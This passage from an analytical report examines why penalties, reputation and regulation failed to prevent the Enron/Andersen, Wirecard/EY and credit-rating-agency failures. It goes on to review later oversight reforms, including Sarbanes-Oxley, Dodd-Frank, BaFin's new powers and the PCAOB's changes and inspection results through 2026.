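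In 2009 a federal judge in New York declined to extend the constitutional protection to ratings that an agency had given only to a small group of investors. Banks sold many complex securities to such groups. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a law that Congress had passed in 1989, after a wave of savings bank failures. The law lets the government seek civil penalties for fraud that affects a federally insured bank. It gives the government ten years to sue, so the suit could still cover ratings from 2004.

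S&P argued that its public statements about its independence and objectivity were "puffery", vague boasting that no reasonable investor would rely on. The judge rejected this argument in July 2013. In February 2015 S&P settled for $1.375 billion, half for the Justice Department and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. The government had sought $5 billion. Moody's settled similar claims for $864 million in January 2017. Both companies agreed to statements of facts about their conduct, but neither admitted breaking the law. Together they also paid $255 million to settle a lawsuit by CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees.

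These were large sums, but the settlements did not require any executive or analyst to pay. Raymond McDaniel, who ran Moody's during the mortgage boom, remained its chief executive until the end of 2020.

### Which part of the deterrence condition was weak

Andersen had the most to gain from approving bad work, relative to the penalty it could expect. Suppose that a fifth of the $52 million Enron paid it each year was profit, and that a strict audit would have cost it the next five years of that profit, which is also $52 million. Suppose also that the partners expected exposure to come after five years and to cost about as much as the Waste Management fine and the Sunbeam settlement together, or $117 million. Discounted for the delay, that loss is worth about $94 million. The penalty would then deter Andersen only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 56 percent.

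Andersen lost its whole business. If its partners had expected to lose even $1 billion, a modest sum for a firm with worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, a 7 percent or so chance of exposure would have been enough to deter them. The penalty was large enough, but the partners had little reason to foresee it. The SEC's case over Andersen's audits of Waste Management was its first fraud case against a major accounting firm in decades, and it ended in a $7 million fine.

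The calculation looks different for EY, because asking a bank directly for confirmation takes so little effort that even a small expected penalty should have made an auditor do it. EY's auditors didn't insist on it, most likely because they thought there was almost no chance of a fraud to expose. An auditor who believes the client is honest sees almost no chance of exposure, so a larger fine changes very little. EY's fine was small and negligence claims were capped, but these weak penalties probably mattered less than the auditors' misplaced trust.

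EY's behavior in 2020 gives this some support. After KPMG reported that it could not verify the revenues, the danger of signing false accounts was obvious. EY insisted on evidence that the cash existed and refused to approve the 2019 accounts. This is how deterrence should work, although KPMG had also shown EY exactly where to look.

The threat of penalties was weak at the rating agencies mainly because punishment was unlikely and long delayed. If Moody's earned the agencies' average margin of 53 percent on its 2006 revenue from rating mortgage securities, four such years would bring in a profit of about $440 million. A penalty of $864 million ten years later is worth about $520 million after discounting for the delay. Even if all of that profit had depended on lenient ratings, a certain penalty would have been enough to deter Moody's, but managers who put the chance of a penalty below 85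 percent would still have expected to come out ahead. If only half of the profit depended on leniency, the threshold would be about 43 percent. Given the agencies' legal protections and their record of avoiding liability, it is hard to believe that anyone at Moody's in 2006 put the chance that high.

The people who made the decisions also bore very little of the loss. Three Andersen partners paid between $30,000 and $50,000 each over Waste Management, seven EY auditors avoided punishment by APAS, and the rating agencies' shareholders bore the losses over the ratings. From the mid-1990s, the large American audit firms became limited liability partnerships, which generally protect a partner's personal wealth from claims over a colleague's work. This reduced partners' incentive to watch one another. The fourteen Andersen partners who decided in February 2001 to keep Enron as a client had less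 of their own money at stake than earlier partners would have had.

In 2021, Germany removed the cap on auditors' liability for grossly negligent audits of listed companies, too late to apply to Wirecard. Lenz, a professor of auditing who gave parliament his views on the bill, supported the change because it would create an effective incentive for careful work. The IDW, the auditors' professional institute, objected that no one could insure against unlimited liability and that it would discourage young people from joining the profession. The lack of insurance is partly an argument for the law, because a penalty deters firms less when insurance covers it. But the institute's concern about the size of the risk is reasonable, since a single claim in the billions could bankrupt a firm, and authorities have been reluctant to let that happen to a large one.

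### Why authorities hesitate to close a large audit firm

Eight firms dominated accounting until the late 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse left four. In 2003 Congress's audit office reported that these four audited 78 percent of American public companies, which made 99 percent of public companies' sales.

A multinational company often cannot choose among all four of the largest audit firms. It needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, and a firm that designed its accounting systems may not be independent enough to audit it. The company may also avoid a firm that audits its closest competitor. If one of the four closed, some companies might have only one realistic candidate left, or none.

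The problem became urgent in 2005, when federal prosecutors had a strong criminal case against KPMG. The firm had sold wealthy clients fraudulent tax shelters, which produced at least $11 billion in fake losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in taxes. That August, KPMG admitted wrongdoing and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the firm keeps its promises. KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor, and the charge was dismissed in January 2007. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organization can harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

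Andersen asked for a deferred prosecution agreement in 2002 but did not get one. Its lawyers warned that an indictment would amount to a death sentence and would punish thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron. Brickey nevertheless thinks the prosecution was justified because Andersen had a record of serious violations, refused to admit guilt as a firm, and had shown after Waste Management that milder penalties did not change its behavior. She regards the threat of prosecution as one of the few remaining incentives that could have changed it.

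Both sides have a good case. The indictment did hurt many innocent people, but if prosecutors will never indict a large firm, the worst it can expect is a fine it can survive. A firm with billions in revenue may accept that risk to keep a valuable client. Each closure also makes the next one less likely, because fewer firms remain to take over the work.

Prosecutors could instead punish the individuals responsible, which would deter partners without closing the firm. They charged more than a dozen former KPMG partners and employees, but in 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. KPMG had agreed to stop partly to avoid being indicted itself.

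APAS was similarly cautious when it banned EY, whatever its reasons. EY could keep its audit clients, so none of them had to find a new auditor at short notice. The firm survived and kept most of the income that a harsher ban would have put at risk.

### Failures that penalties may have prevented

Defenders of penalties can reply that these cases are a biased sample. An auditor who refuses to sign false accounts for fear of a fine rarely makes the news. The client may quietly correct the figures, or a dishonest manager may never try to falsify them. A sample of scandals excludes these successes, so three famous failures cannot show that penalties are useless.

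This objection is correct, and we cannot answer it by counting scandals. Suppose that auditors would knowingly approve 100 false sets of accounts without penalties, and that penalties prevent half of those approvals. If one in four of the remaining 50 is discovered, the public sees 12 or 13 scandals. It would see the same number if penalties had no effect and auditors would have approved only 50 without them. Tougher enforcement can even raise the number of known failures, because investigators find more of them.

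To measure the effect of penalties, researchers would need a change that applied to some audits and not others. A promising example is Germany's 2021 law, which exposed auditors of listed companies to unlimited liability for gross negligence but kept a cap for auditors of most other companies. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change, ideally alongside auditors of listed companies in a country that did not change its rules.

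They would also need a measure of audit quality that does not depend on scandals. Inspectors could draw audits at random and check, for instance, whether the auditor obtained bank confirmations directly and made the client correct the errors the audit found. Following the clients that auditors dropped would be important too, because if heavier penalties only drive the riskiest companies to smaller and weaker audit firms, the large firms' records will improve while just as many false accounts reach investors.

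## Why did the fear of losing a good name not prevent them?

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly 0.6 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion. The rest came from clients who paid largely because investors trusted Andersen's signature. A firm that wanted to protect that trust should have refused to sign Enron's accounts, even if Enron then left.

In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, Coffee said that an auditor once "had to be irrational" to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than one percent of its revenue. He thought this had changed because auditors now used the audit to sell consulting, which made each client far more valuable. A column on FindLaw explains that changing auditors is expensive and makes investors nervous, so a company normally has reason to listen to bad news from its auditor. But an auditor with large consulting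 fees at stake has less reason to deliver that news.

Consulting fees surely made Andersen more eager to keep Enron as a client, but the 0.6 percent already includes them. Even the $100 million a year that Andersen's partners reportedly hoped for would have been only about 1 percent of the firm's revenue.

### The firm and the partner

A better explanation is that the firm's incentives differ from the partner's, which can be true even when the firm's name is worth billions. Suppose an audit firm would gain $50 million by approving false accounts and would lose business worth $5 billion if the truth came out. With a 10 percent chance of exposure and a discount factor of 0.6 for delay, its expected loss is $300 million, six times the gain, so the firm should refuse.

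The partner gains $1 million by keeping the client and would lose $3 million if the truth came out. With the same chance of exposure and the same delay, the partner's expected loss is only $180,000, so the partner is better off signing. To change this, the firm would have to put almost $17 million of the partner's own money at risk or raise the chance of exposure to about 56 percent. Letting someone else decide is easier, but at Andersen the Houston team could override the specialists.

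A local office can also depend heavily on a client that hardly matters to the firm as a whole. A client like Enron would supply about a fifth of the revenue of an office that takes in $250 million a year. Skinner and Srinivasan's *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* cites earlier research in which the local office helped explain both an auditor's dependence on its clients and the quality of its audits.

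This does not fully explain Andersen's behavior, because fourteen senior partners discussed Enron in February 2001 and decided to keep it as a client. In the example, a firm that expects exposure to cost it $5 billion should sign only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below about 1.7 percent. But Andersen's leaders may have expected exposure to cost much less. The accounting failures at Waste Management and Sunbeam were public by then, and Andersen was still one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. If the firm in the example thought exposure would cost it only $500 million of business, its expected loss would be $30 million, and the firm too would do better to sign.

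### How an agency builds trust and then spends it

Differences between a firm and its partners explain less about the rating agencies, where pressure to win deals extended to senior managers. S&P told the SEC in 2002 that the continuing value of its ratings business discouraged it from inflating ratings. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examined this defense with a formal model. *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* (Lo, 2012) explained and extended that model.

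In each period a new company wants to sell securities to pay for a project. The company and the agency know whether the project is good, but investors don't. Investors buy only if the agency gives a good rating, and the agency collects its fee only if they buy. An honest agency always reports the truth, while an opportunistic one reports whatever earns it the most over time. Investors don't know which kind the agency is, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being honest.

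If an opportunistic agency tells the truth about a bad project, it gives up the fee, but investors become more confident that it is honest. If it lies, it collects the fee, but when investors later learn that the project was bad, its reputation falls to zero and it loses all its future business. An opportunistic agency that expects plenty of future business may therefore give honest ratings for years.

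Mathis and colleagues found that the fear of losing its reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and if its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. Investors would stop buying if an agency they already doubted lied often, but they go on trusting one they think is almost certainly honest. An agency can therefore build that trust with accurate ratings and then use it to sell inflated ones.

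A rough example shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose an agency's ordinary bond ratings will bring in future profits worth $2 billion, which it will lose if investors catch it inflating ratings on complex products. If the chance of exposure is one in two and the discount factor for delay is 0.8, the expected loss is $800 million. The agency is then financially better off staying honest if lax ratings would earn it $200 million, but not if a boom raises that to $1 billion.

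By 2007 structured finance supplied nearly half of S&P's ratings revenue, so the risk described in the model applies to S&P. Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA by the three main agencies rose over about eight years. Their model predicts this rise, but an agency that sincerely but wrongly expected house prices to keep rising would also have given more AAA ratings.

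The real agencies also lost much less than the model assumes. Moody's revenue fell from about $2.3 billion in 2007 to less than $1.8 billion in 2008, but was back to about $2.3 billion by 2011. Investors stopped trusting the agencies' grades on mortgage securities, but companies kept paying for ratings on their ordinary bonds. If managers at Moody's expected this, they had even less reason to be strict than the model implies.

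Lo concluded that competition makes rating agencies less careful, although one aim of the 2006 law on rating agencies was to increase competition. Most of an agency's profit comes from rating good projects, and a rival forces it to charge less for those ratings, so a good reputation becomes less valuable. The short-term gain from lying about a bad project stays the same, so the agency lies more often. Lo cites research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn suggesting that more competition in the ratings industry made ratings friendlier to issuers and less informative.

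### Trusting investors in a boom

Lo assumes that investors understand the agency's incentives. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also includes investors who take ratings at face value. These might be pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how their investments perform, or who are allowed to buy only securities with good ratings.

In this model the agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good, then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer can buy the rating and publish it, or refuse and publish nothing. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency made an honest mistake or ignored a bad signal. They forgive an honest mistake, but an agency that lied loses its future profits. After a bad signal, the agency therefore inflates the rating if

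**fee > e × p × ρ**

Here e is the probability that the signal is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of the agency's reputation.

Suppose the signal is correct 80 percent of the time, a bad investment has a 25 percent chance of default, and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. The expected cost of lying is $2 million, so a $1 million fee would not tempt the agency to lie. In a boom, when even weak borrowers can refinance their loans, the chance of default might fall to 5 percent. The expected cost of lying would then be $400,000, and the same fee would be tempting.

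A boom may also bring in more trusting investors, so issuers will pay more for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Adam Ashcraft and two coauthors, who found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. This fits the model, although old data and overworked analysts would also have made ratings worse then.

Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that it is "somewhat extreme" to assume that investors can always recognize a lie after a default. In practice an agency can nearly always claim an honest mistake, as the agencies did after 2007, so the threat to their reputations was probably weaker than the formula suggests.

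The cost of accurate ratings can also change. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, good analysts are harder to keep when banks are hiring, so careful work costs more just when a carelessly rated security is less likely to default. This is consistent with Moody's trouble filling open positions.

### Ratings as permission to invest

Eight years before the mass downgrades, Partnoy (1999) argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* that customers kept paying for ratings he considered uninformative because the agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". If a rule limits how many junk bonds an insurer may hold, an investment-grade rating lets the insurer buy more of a bond. A company that wants to sell bonds to insurers will pay for that rating even if it contains no new information. Because the SEC recognized only a few agencies, companies could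 not easily get such a rating elsewhere.

Thomas McGuire, then an executive vice president at Moody's, also warned at an SEC event in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in his business. Partnoy proposed that regulators instead rely on credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding risky bonds. Spreads rise as soon as investors become worried.

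Ratings of corporate bonds probably contained useful information. W. Braddock Hickman found that between 1900 and 1943, 10 percent of the debt in Moody's top category defaulted, compared with more than 40 percent in a category just below investment grade. Partnoy wrote that some evidence suggests such accuracy came more from corrections after bad news than from prediction. In October 1998, for instance, the credit quality of most bonds fell sharply while most ratings stayed the same. Partnoy's argument still matters if customers would have kept paying for less accurate ratings, and the quick recovery of Moody's revenue suggests that many would have.

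Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic about reputation. In their model, it ensures that ratings reflect sound judgments, although issuers can still distort what investors see by hiding ratings they dislike. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the fact that issuers pay for them. Partnoy would agree about the regulators. If a rule creates demand for ratings regardless of their quality, an agency with a bad name can still find customers.

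### What Andersen and EY lost

Once a failure is public, an auditor's reputation can suffer quickly, partly because the failure also hurts its other clients. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes a model in which investors judge an auditor by all the reports it has issued. If one report proves bad, they trust the others less, and the share prices of the auditor's other clients fall. Even an honest company then has a reason to find another auditor.

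*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) examined how the damage to Andersen's reputation after Enron affected its other clients. In the three days after Andersen admitted that it had shredded a significant number of documents, these clients' shares fell by a statistically significant amount, and the fall was larger for clients of its Houston office. The paper concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits.

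Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree disputed this in 2008, arguing that other news on those days could explain the fall, because Andersen's clients were concentrated in different industries from its rivals' clients. That objection is especially serious for Houston, where many clients were energy companies. The clients' shares fell again when news of Andersen's indictment came out in March, but by then investors also had to worry about whether Andersen would survive. An auditor's bankruptcy makes it harder for shareholders to recover money by suing it, so it can hurt them even if the audits were good.

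Clients' decisions are more convincing evidence. Merck, Delta Air Lines and FedEx left Andersen before its indictment, although this may have been partly because they saw the criminal case coming.

Auditors in Japan had little to fear from lawsuits, so a case there helps separate the effect of reputation from that of litigation. Skinner and Srinivasan studied ChuoAoyama, a large audit firm that had failed to stop an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of its clients left after the regulator suspended it for two months in 2006. The suspension must have pushed some of them out, but it doesn't explain why they stayed away afterwards.

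EY Germany also lost important clients after Wirecard. Koch and Grosseastroth (2022) cite surveys showing that its standing among German executives had suffered. Commerzbank and the asset manager DWS were the first to leave, and Accounting Today's *Wirecard woes mount for Ernst & Young as clients cut auditor* reported that the German government was considering dropping EY as auditor of the state-owned bank KfW. KfW later left too. City AM's *EY Germany likely to slash hundreds of jobs* reports that the firm then planned to cut 40 partners and 380 staff to improve its profits.

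These losses were probably more painful than the €500,000 fine, especially for the 40 partners. But they came after Wirecard's collapse, five years after the *Financial Times* began questioning its accounts. The three clients were also unusual in having lost money on Wirecard. Commerzbank and a KfW subsidiary had lent to it, and DWS funds had owned its shares. A company that may want to sue its auditor has a good reason to replace it, whatever it thinks of the auditor's other work. EY Germany said it had changed its management team and how it assesses fraud risk, so the scandal may have made it more careful with later clients.

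### When a good name is enough

Reputation works best when customers can see fairly soon whether the overseer has done a good job. An overseer whose mistakes come to light within months has much more to fear than EY did at Wirecard, where for years investors could not tell its opinions from ones based on careful work. Daily trading in insurance against a company's default can help, because the price may show that a rating is too high long before the company fails to pay.

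The fear of losing a good name also works only if the client benefits from a strict auditor. An honest company that needs to raise money will pay more for an auditor whom investors trust. Enron's managers also needed an auditor with a good name, but they wanted one that would accept their accounting. They had a large say in whether Andersen kept the work, so Andersen could lose Enron's business by being strict long before lax audits hurt its standing with investors.

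Finally, for reputation to discipline an auditor, dissatisfied clients must be able to switch to another one. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that the supply of auditors is limited, and that a company has to search for a new one, which then has to learn the business from scratch. A multinational may therefore stay with a firm it no longer fully trusts.

However, more competition does not always help. The economist Johannes Hörner showed in 2002 that competition can make sellers in ordinary markets more careful because unhappy customers can easily leave. Commerzbank, which wanted accounts that investors would believe, could leave EY for another large firm. The Chase banker who complained to Moody's in 2007 could also go elsewhere, but he wanted a higher grade, so the risk of losing him gave Moody's no reason to be more careful.

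## Do scandals lead to better oversight, and does the improvement last?

Congress changed the rules for auditors in 2002 and for rating agencies in 2010, and the German parliament abolished Germany's two-tier system of accounting enforcement in 2021. Each reform closed gaps that the preceding scandal had exposed. But companies still pay their own auditors, and issuers still pay for most ratings. The American audit regulator has lost funding and most of its leaders since 2025, and its inspection results have become hard to interpret.

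### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the PCAOB

Enron alone might not have produced a law as strong as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The accounting profession was still fighting the Senate's bill on June 25, 2002, when the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, announced that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. President George W. Bush signed the act five weeks later.

The law ended the profession's self-regulation and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes audit standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its five members, only two of whom may be certified accountants. Fees on public companies and broker-dealers fund the board, so audit firms cannot stop an inspection by refusing to pay for it, as they did with the Public Oversight Board.

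PCAOB inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. They read the files of individual audits, and the law lets them choose audits that are the subject of a lawsuit, which peer reviewers had typically left out.

Other provisions dealt with Andersen's conflicts of interest. Auditors may no longer do internal auditing or many kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. An audit committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires and pays the auditor, and the lead partner must give up the client after five years. The SEC must also review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, which had been only a goal.

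These changes would have made Enron's accounting harder to approve, but they might not have stopped it. Enron's audit committee was satisfied with Andersen, so it would probably have hired the firm anyway. PCAOB inspectors could have reviewed the Enron audit only if they had selected it, and only after Andersen had signed its opinion.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

In 2014 inspectors from the new regulator, the PCAOB, criticized KPMG's audits about twice as often as those of its competitors. The next year KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. He took confidential documents with him and told his new superiors which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

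In 2016 and early 2017, KPMG received newer lists from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who hoped to get a job at KPMG. An audit firm has 45 days after it issues an opinion to complete the file. KPMG partners used the 2016 list to go back over the selected bank audits within those 45 days, so they could fix the files before the inspectors saw them. David Middendorf, the partner responsible for audit quality across the American firm, was among those involved.

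The PCAOB had not discovered the leak when a KPMG partner reported it inside the firm in February 2017. KPMG then told the regulators and dismissed six people, including the head of its audit practice. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

A sample of audits is evidence about the rest only if the firm does not know in advance which ones the inspectors will pick. Suppose 40 percent of a firm's audits have serious faults, and the firm steals the list of audits to be inspected and repairs three quarters of the faulty ones on it. The inspectors will find serious faults in 10 percent of their sample, even though the firm's other audits are as bad as before. KPMG evidently feared the inspections, but it responded by improving its inspection results rather than the general quality of its audits.

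The conflict of interest that made the leak possible would be hard to remove, because the PCAOB needs inspectors who understand large audits, and the firms it inspects are the main employers of such people.

### What Dodd-Frank changed for rating agencies

The SEC used to wait for a crisis before examining rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required it to set up an office that examines every recognized agency once a year. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, an agency's sales staff may not take part in ratings. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose securities the analyst rated, the agency must check those ratings for bias. Banks must also publish the findings of any outside firm they hire to check the loans behind a security.

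Congress also told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, much as Partnoy had proposed in 1999. This weakened the "regulatory license", although state insurance rules still rely on ratings. The ban on regulating the substance of ratings stayed in force.

The issuer-pays model also survived, although in May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board choose the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. This would have stopped banks from avoiding a strict agency by taking their deals elsewhere. House and Senate negotiators replaced the proposal with a study, which the SEC published in 2012, and the SEC never created the board. One serious objection was that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. The board could have rewarded accuracy with more assignments, but it may take years to find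 out whether a AAA rating was accurate.

The repeal of the agencies' exemption from liability for false statements in sales documents had almost no effect. The agencies then refused to let issuers cite their ratings in these documents. SEC rules required the documents for many asset-backed securities to include the ratings, so issuers could not go ahead with those sales. On July 22, 2010, one day after the law took effect, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. They later extended this permission indefinitely.

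The pressure to win deals has continued. In 2015 S&P paid the SEC $58 million, mostly over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities in 2011. The SEC's enforcement director said S&P had loosened its criteria to win business and then obscured the change from investors. In 2022 S&P paid another $20 million because sales staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage deal in 2017. The second case is more encouraging because S&P itself reported the pressure to the SEC, and by then a specific rule prohibited it.

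### Germany after the two-tier system

Since January 2022, BaFin has been solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts. Most of the accounting panel's staff moved to BaFin. BaFin's *After Wirecard* (2021) said that the two-tier model had "proved inefficient" and that BaFin could now summon a company's managers and auditors and carry out forensic investigations.

According to BaFin's *Financial reporting enforcement*, the regulator can also demand information from anyone if there are concrete signs of false accounting, and can search premises and seize assets if the suspected breach is significant. These powers also apply to banks, which closes the main gap in the Wirecard case. BaFin can exchange information with the audit watchdog APAS, and the law bars BaFin staff from most trading in shares and bonds.

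The strongest powers still depend on what BaFin counts as a concrete sign. If officials judged press reports the way BaFin judged those about Wirecard in 2017, they would still have no grounds to question the banks.

On July 18, 2024, the European regulator ESMA published its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024), which covered Germany's progress on the recommendations made after Wirecard. ESMA found that BaFin now fully complied with its guidelines (IEU Monitoring, 2024). But BaFin still lacked full authority to check what its staff owned, and some areas remained open to influence, according to Vixio's *EU Financial Supervisor Satisfied With Germany's Post-Wirecard Progress* (2024). ESMA also said Germany still had to implement the new framework "fully and effectively". The German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, in *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, noted that ESMA made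 its criticisms quietly, without a press conference.

According to its 2024 annual report, BaFin was responsible for 447 companies that year and completed 46 examinations, finding errors in 10. In 2023 it completed 42 and found errors in 15. Over the two years, it found errors in 11 of the 15 examinations that began with a specific suspicion, compared with 14 of the 73 random ones. Following up on tips therefore seems well worth the effort, though one would expect more errors where there is already evidence of them.

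The old panel had averaged about 100 cases a year. More companies were listed then, and BaFin may be examining each one more thoroughly, so the lower number does not necessarily mean weaker enforcement. BaFin has also challenged a prominent property company, Adler Real Estate, finding several errors in its 2019 accounts, including one in the €375 million valuation of a building project in Düsseldorf. But it has not yet had to deal with a fraud like Wirecard's.

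### The PCAOB since 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate removed this provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and in early 2026 the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

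The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins called this "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent.

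These cuts followed years of rapid growth. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Christina Ho, then a board member, pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40 percent from 2022 to 2025 and that the PCAOB regularly spent less than it was allowed. By her figure, the 2027 budget would still be more than a fifth larger than the 2022 budget, before adjusting for inflation. She argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified more staff, falling rates should justify fewer. Another member, in a statement on the same budget, warned about losing skilled people and noted that the results of such choices might not be known for several years.

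Enforcement slowed sharply after Williams left. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 28 completed audit cases in 2025 before she left and five after. The PCAOB imposed more than 98 percent of that year's $17.6 million in audit penalties while she was in charge. Some slowdown is normal when leaders change, but the PCAOB has also begun to loosen its rules. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. By August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

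Logothetis wants inspections to focus on audit firms' systems of quality control. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that a small, non-statistical sample of audits gives an incomplete picture of a firm. He cited Andersen, where he said people knew the right accounting answer but the firm's system did not ensure that it prevailed.

Andersen's case is also a warning about this approach, because the firm's system passed Deloitte's review in 2001. Logothetis promised that inspectors would continue to read individual files and would choose them less predictably. The change could be an improvement if they do, but if budget cuts lead them to read far fewer files, inspections could resemble the old peer reviews.

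### Two explanations for the better inspection results

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
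|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The firms credit better audits for the fall. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's advocacy group, attributes the lower rates to firms fixing problems that earlier inspections had found. The group also pointed out that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement. A deficiency is a gap in the auditor's evidence, and the accounts may still be correct.

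George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is skeptical of the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 percent. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026), he wrote that the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued. He put the probability that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study in 2025 of that year's improvement, but offered no explanation for the much larger one in 2026.

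The dates of the reports also made Kramer suspicious. In 2025 all four were dated February 26. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the different dates is that the board removed some of its inspectors' findings. EY had the largest improvement and the latest report, and both the PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant used to work there. Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of any decision about EY.

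He admits that this is speculation. His probability rules out luck only if the audits were a random sample. The PCAOB chooses most audits because of their risk, so a change in which audits it picked could also have lowered the rate. The acting chair had said before the new board took office that preliminary results for 2025 showed fewer deficiencies, so the new members cannot be responsible for the whole fall. The PCAOB was, however, under political pressure well before they arrived.

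Stricter enforcement may also have had an effect. According to Cornerstone Research, the PCAOB imposed $83 million in audit penalties during Williams's three and a half years in charge, 76 percent of the total in its history. The firms did most of the audits inspected in 2025 before she left, so they had a strong reason to be careful.

The results for BDO and Grant Thornton fit both explanations. Their combined rate fell from 54 to 34 percent, which could mean that the whole industry improved or that inspectors became more lenient with everyone. The Big Four's rate fell by a larger proportion, which could be because the most influential firms got special treatment or because they have more money to invest in better audits. Some real improvement seems likely, since the rates had begun to fall before the political pressure started, but it is unclear how much of the last drop was real.

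### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

The published rate depends on how many inspected audits are faulty and how many of those faulty audits appear in the final reports. If 30 percent of inspected audits have serious faults and the reports include two thirds of those audits, the published rate is 20 percent. It would fall to 8 percent if only 12 percent of the audits were faulty, but also if the audits stayed the same and the reports included only about a quarter of the faulty ones.

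Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing the inspectors' original findings with the final reports. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps the draft reports, the firms' objections and any requests for SEC review confidential. It also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm addresses them within a year. Kramer notes that even if the fall has an innocent explanation, the PCAOB and the SEC might not be allowed to give it.

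This secrecy protects sensitive information about the companies whose audits are inspected, and it protects audit firms from draft findings that may turn out to be wrong. A firm may also be more willing to fix a weakness if doing so keeps it out of the news. But investors cannot check whether the regulator has become too lenient, and a firm that has improved cannot easily prove it.

Audit committees and Congress could learn more. Audit firms may show their findings to their clients' audit committees, so a committee could ask what changed between the draft and the final report. Kramer also thinks Congress could demand the documents, though no court has decided whether the confidentiality rules would prevent this. Audit committees would learn mainly about their own auditor, so only Congress is well placed to examine the regulator's decisions about all four firms.

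### Do reforms fade with public attention?

In a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act, Coffee argued that financial reform follows a cycle. Investors are numerous and poorly organized, and most lose too little from weak rules to lobby for better ones, while banks and audit firms are few and have much more at stake. A crisis makes so many voters angry that politicians gain by acting against the industry. Once attention fades, the industry keeps lobbying over how officials write, fund and enforce the rules, and oversight weakens.

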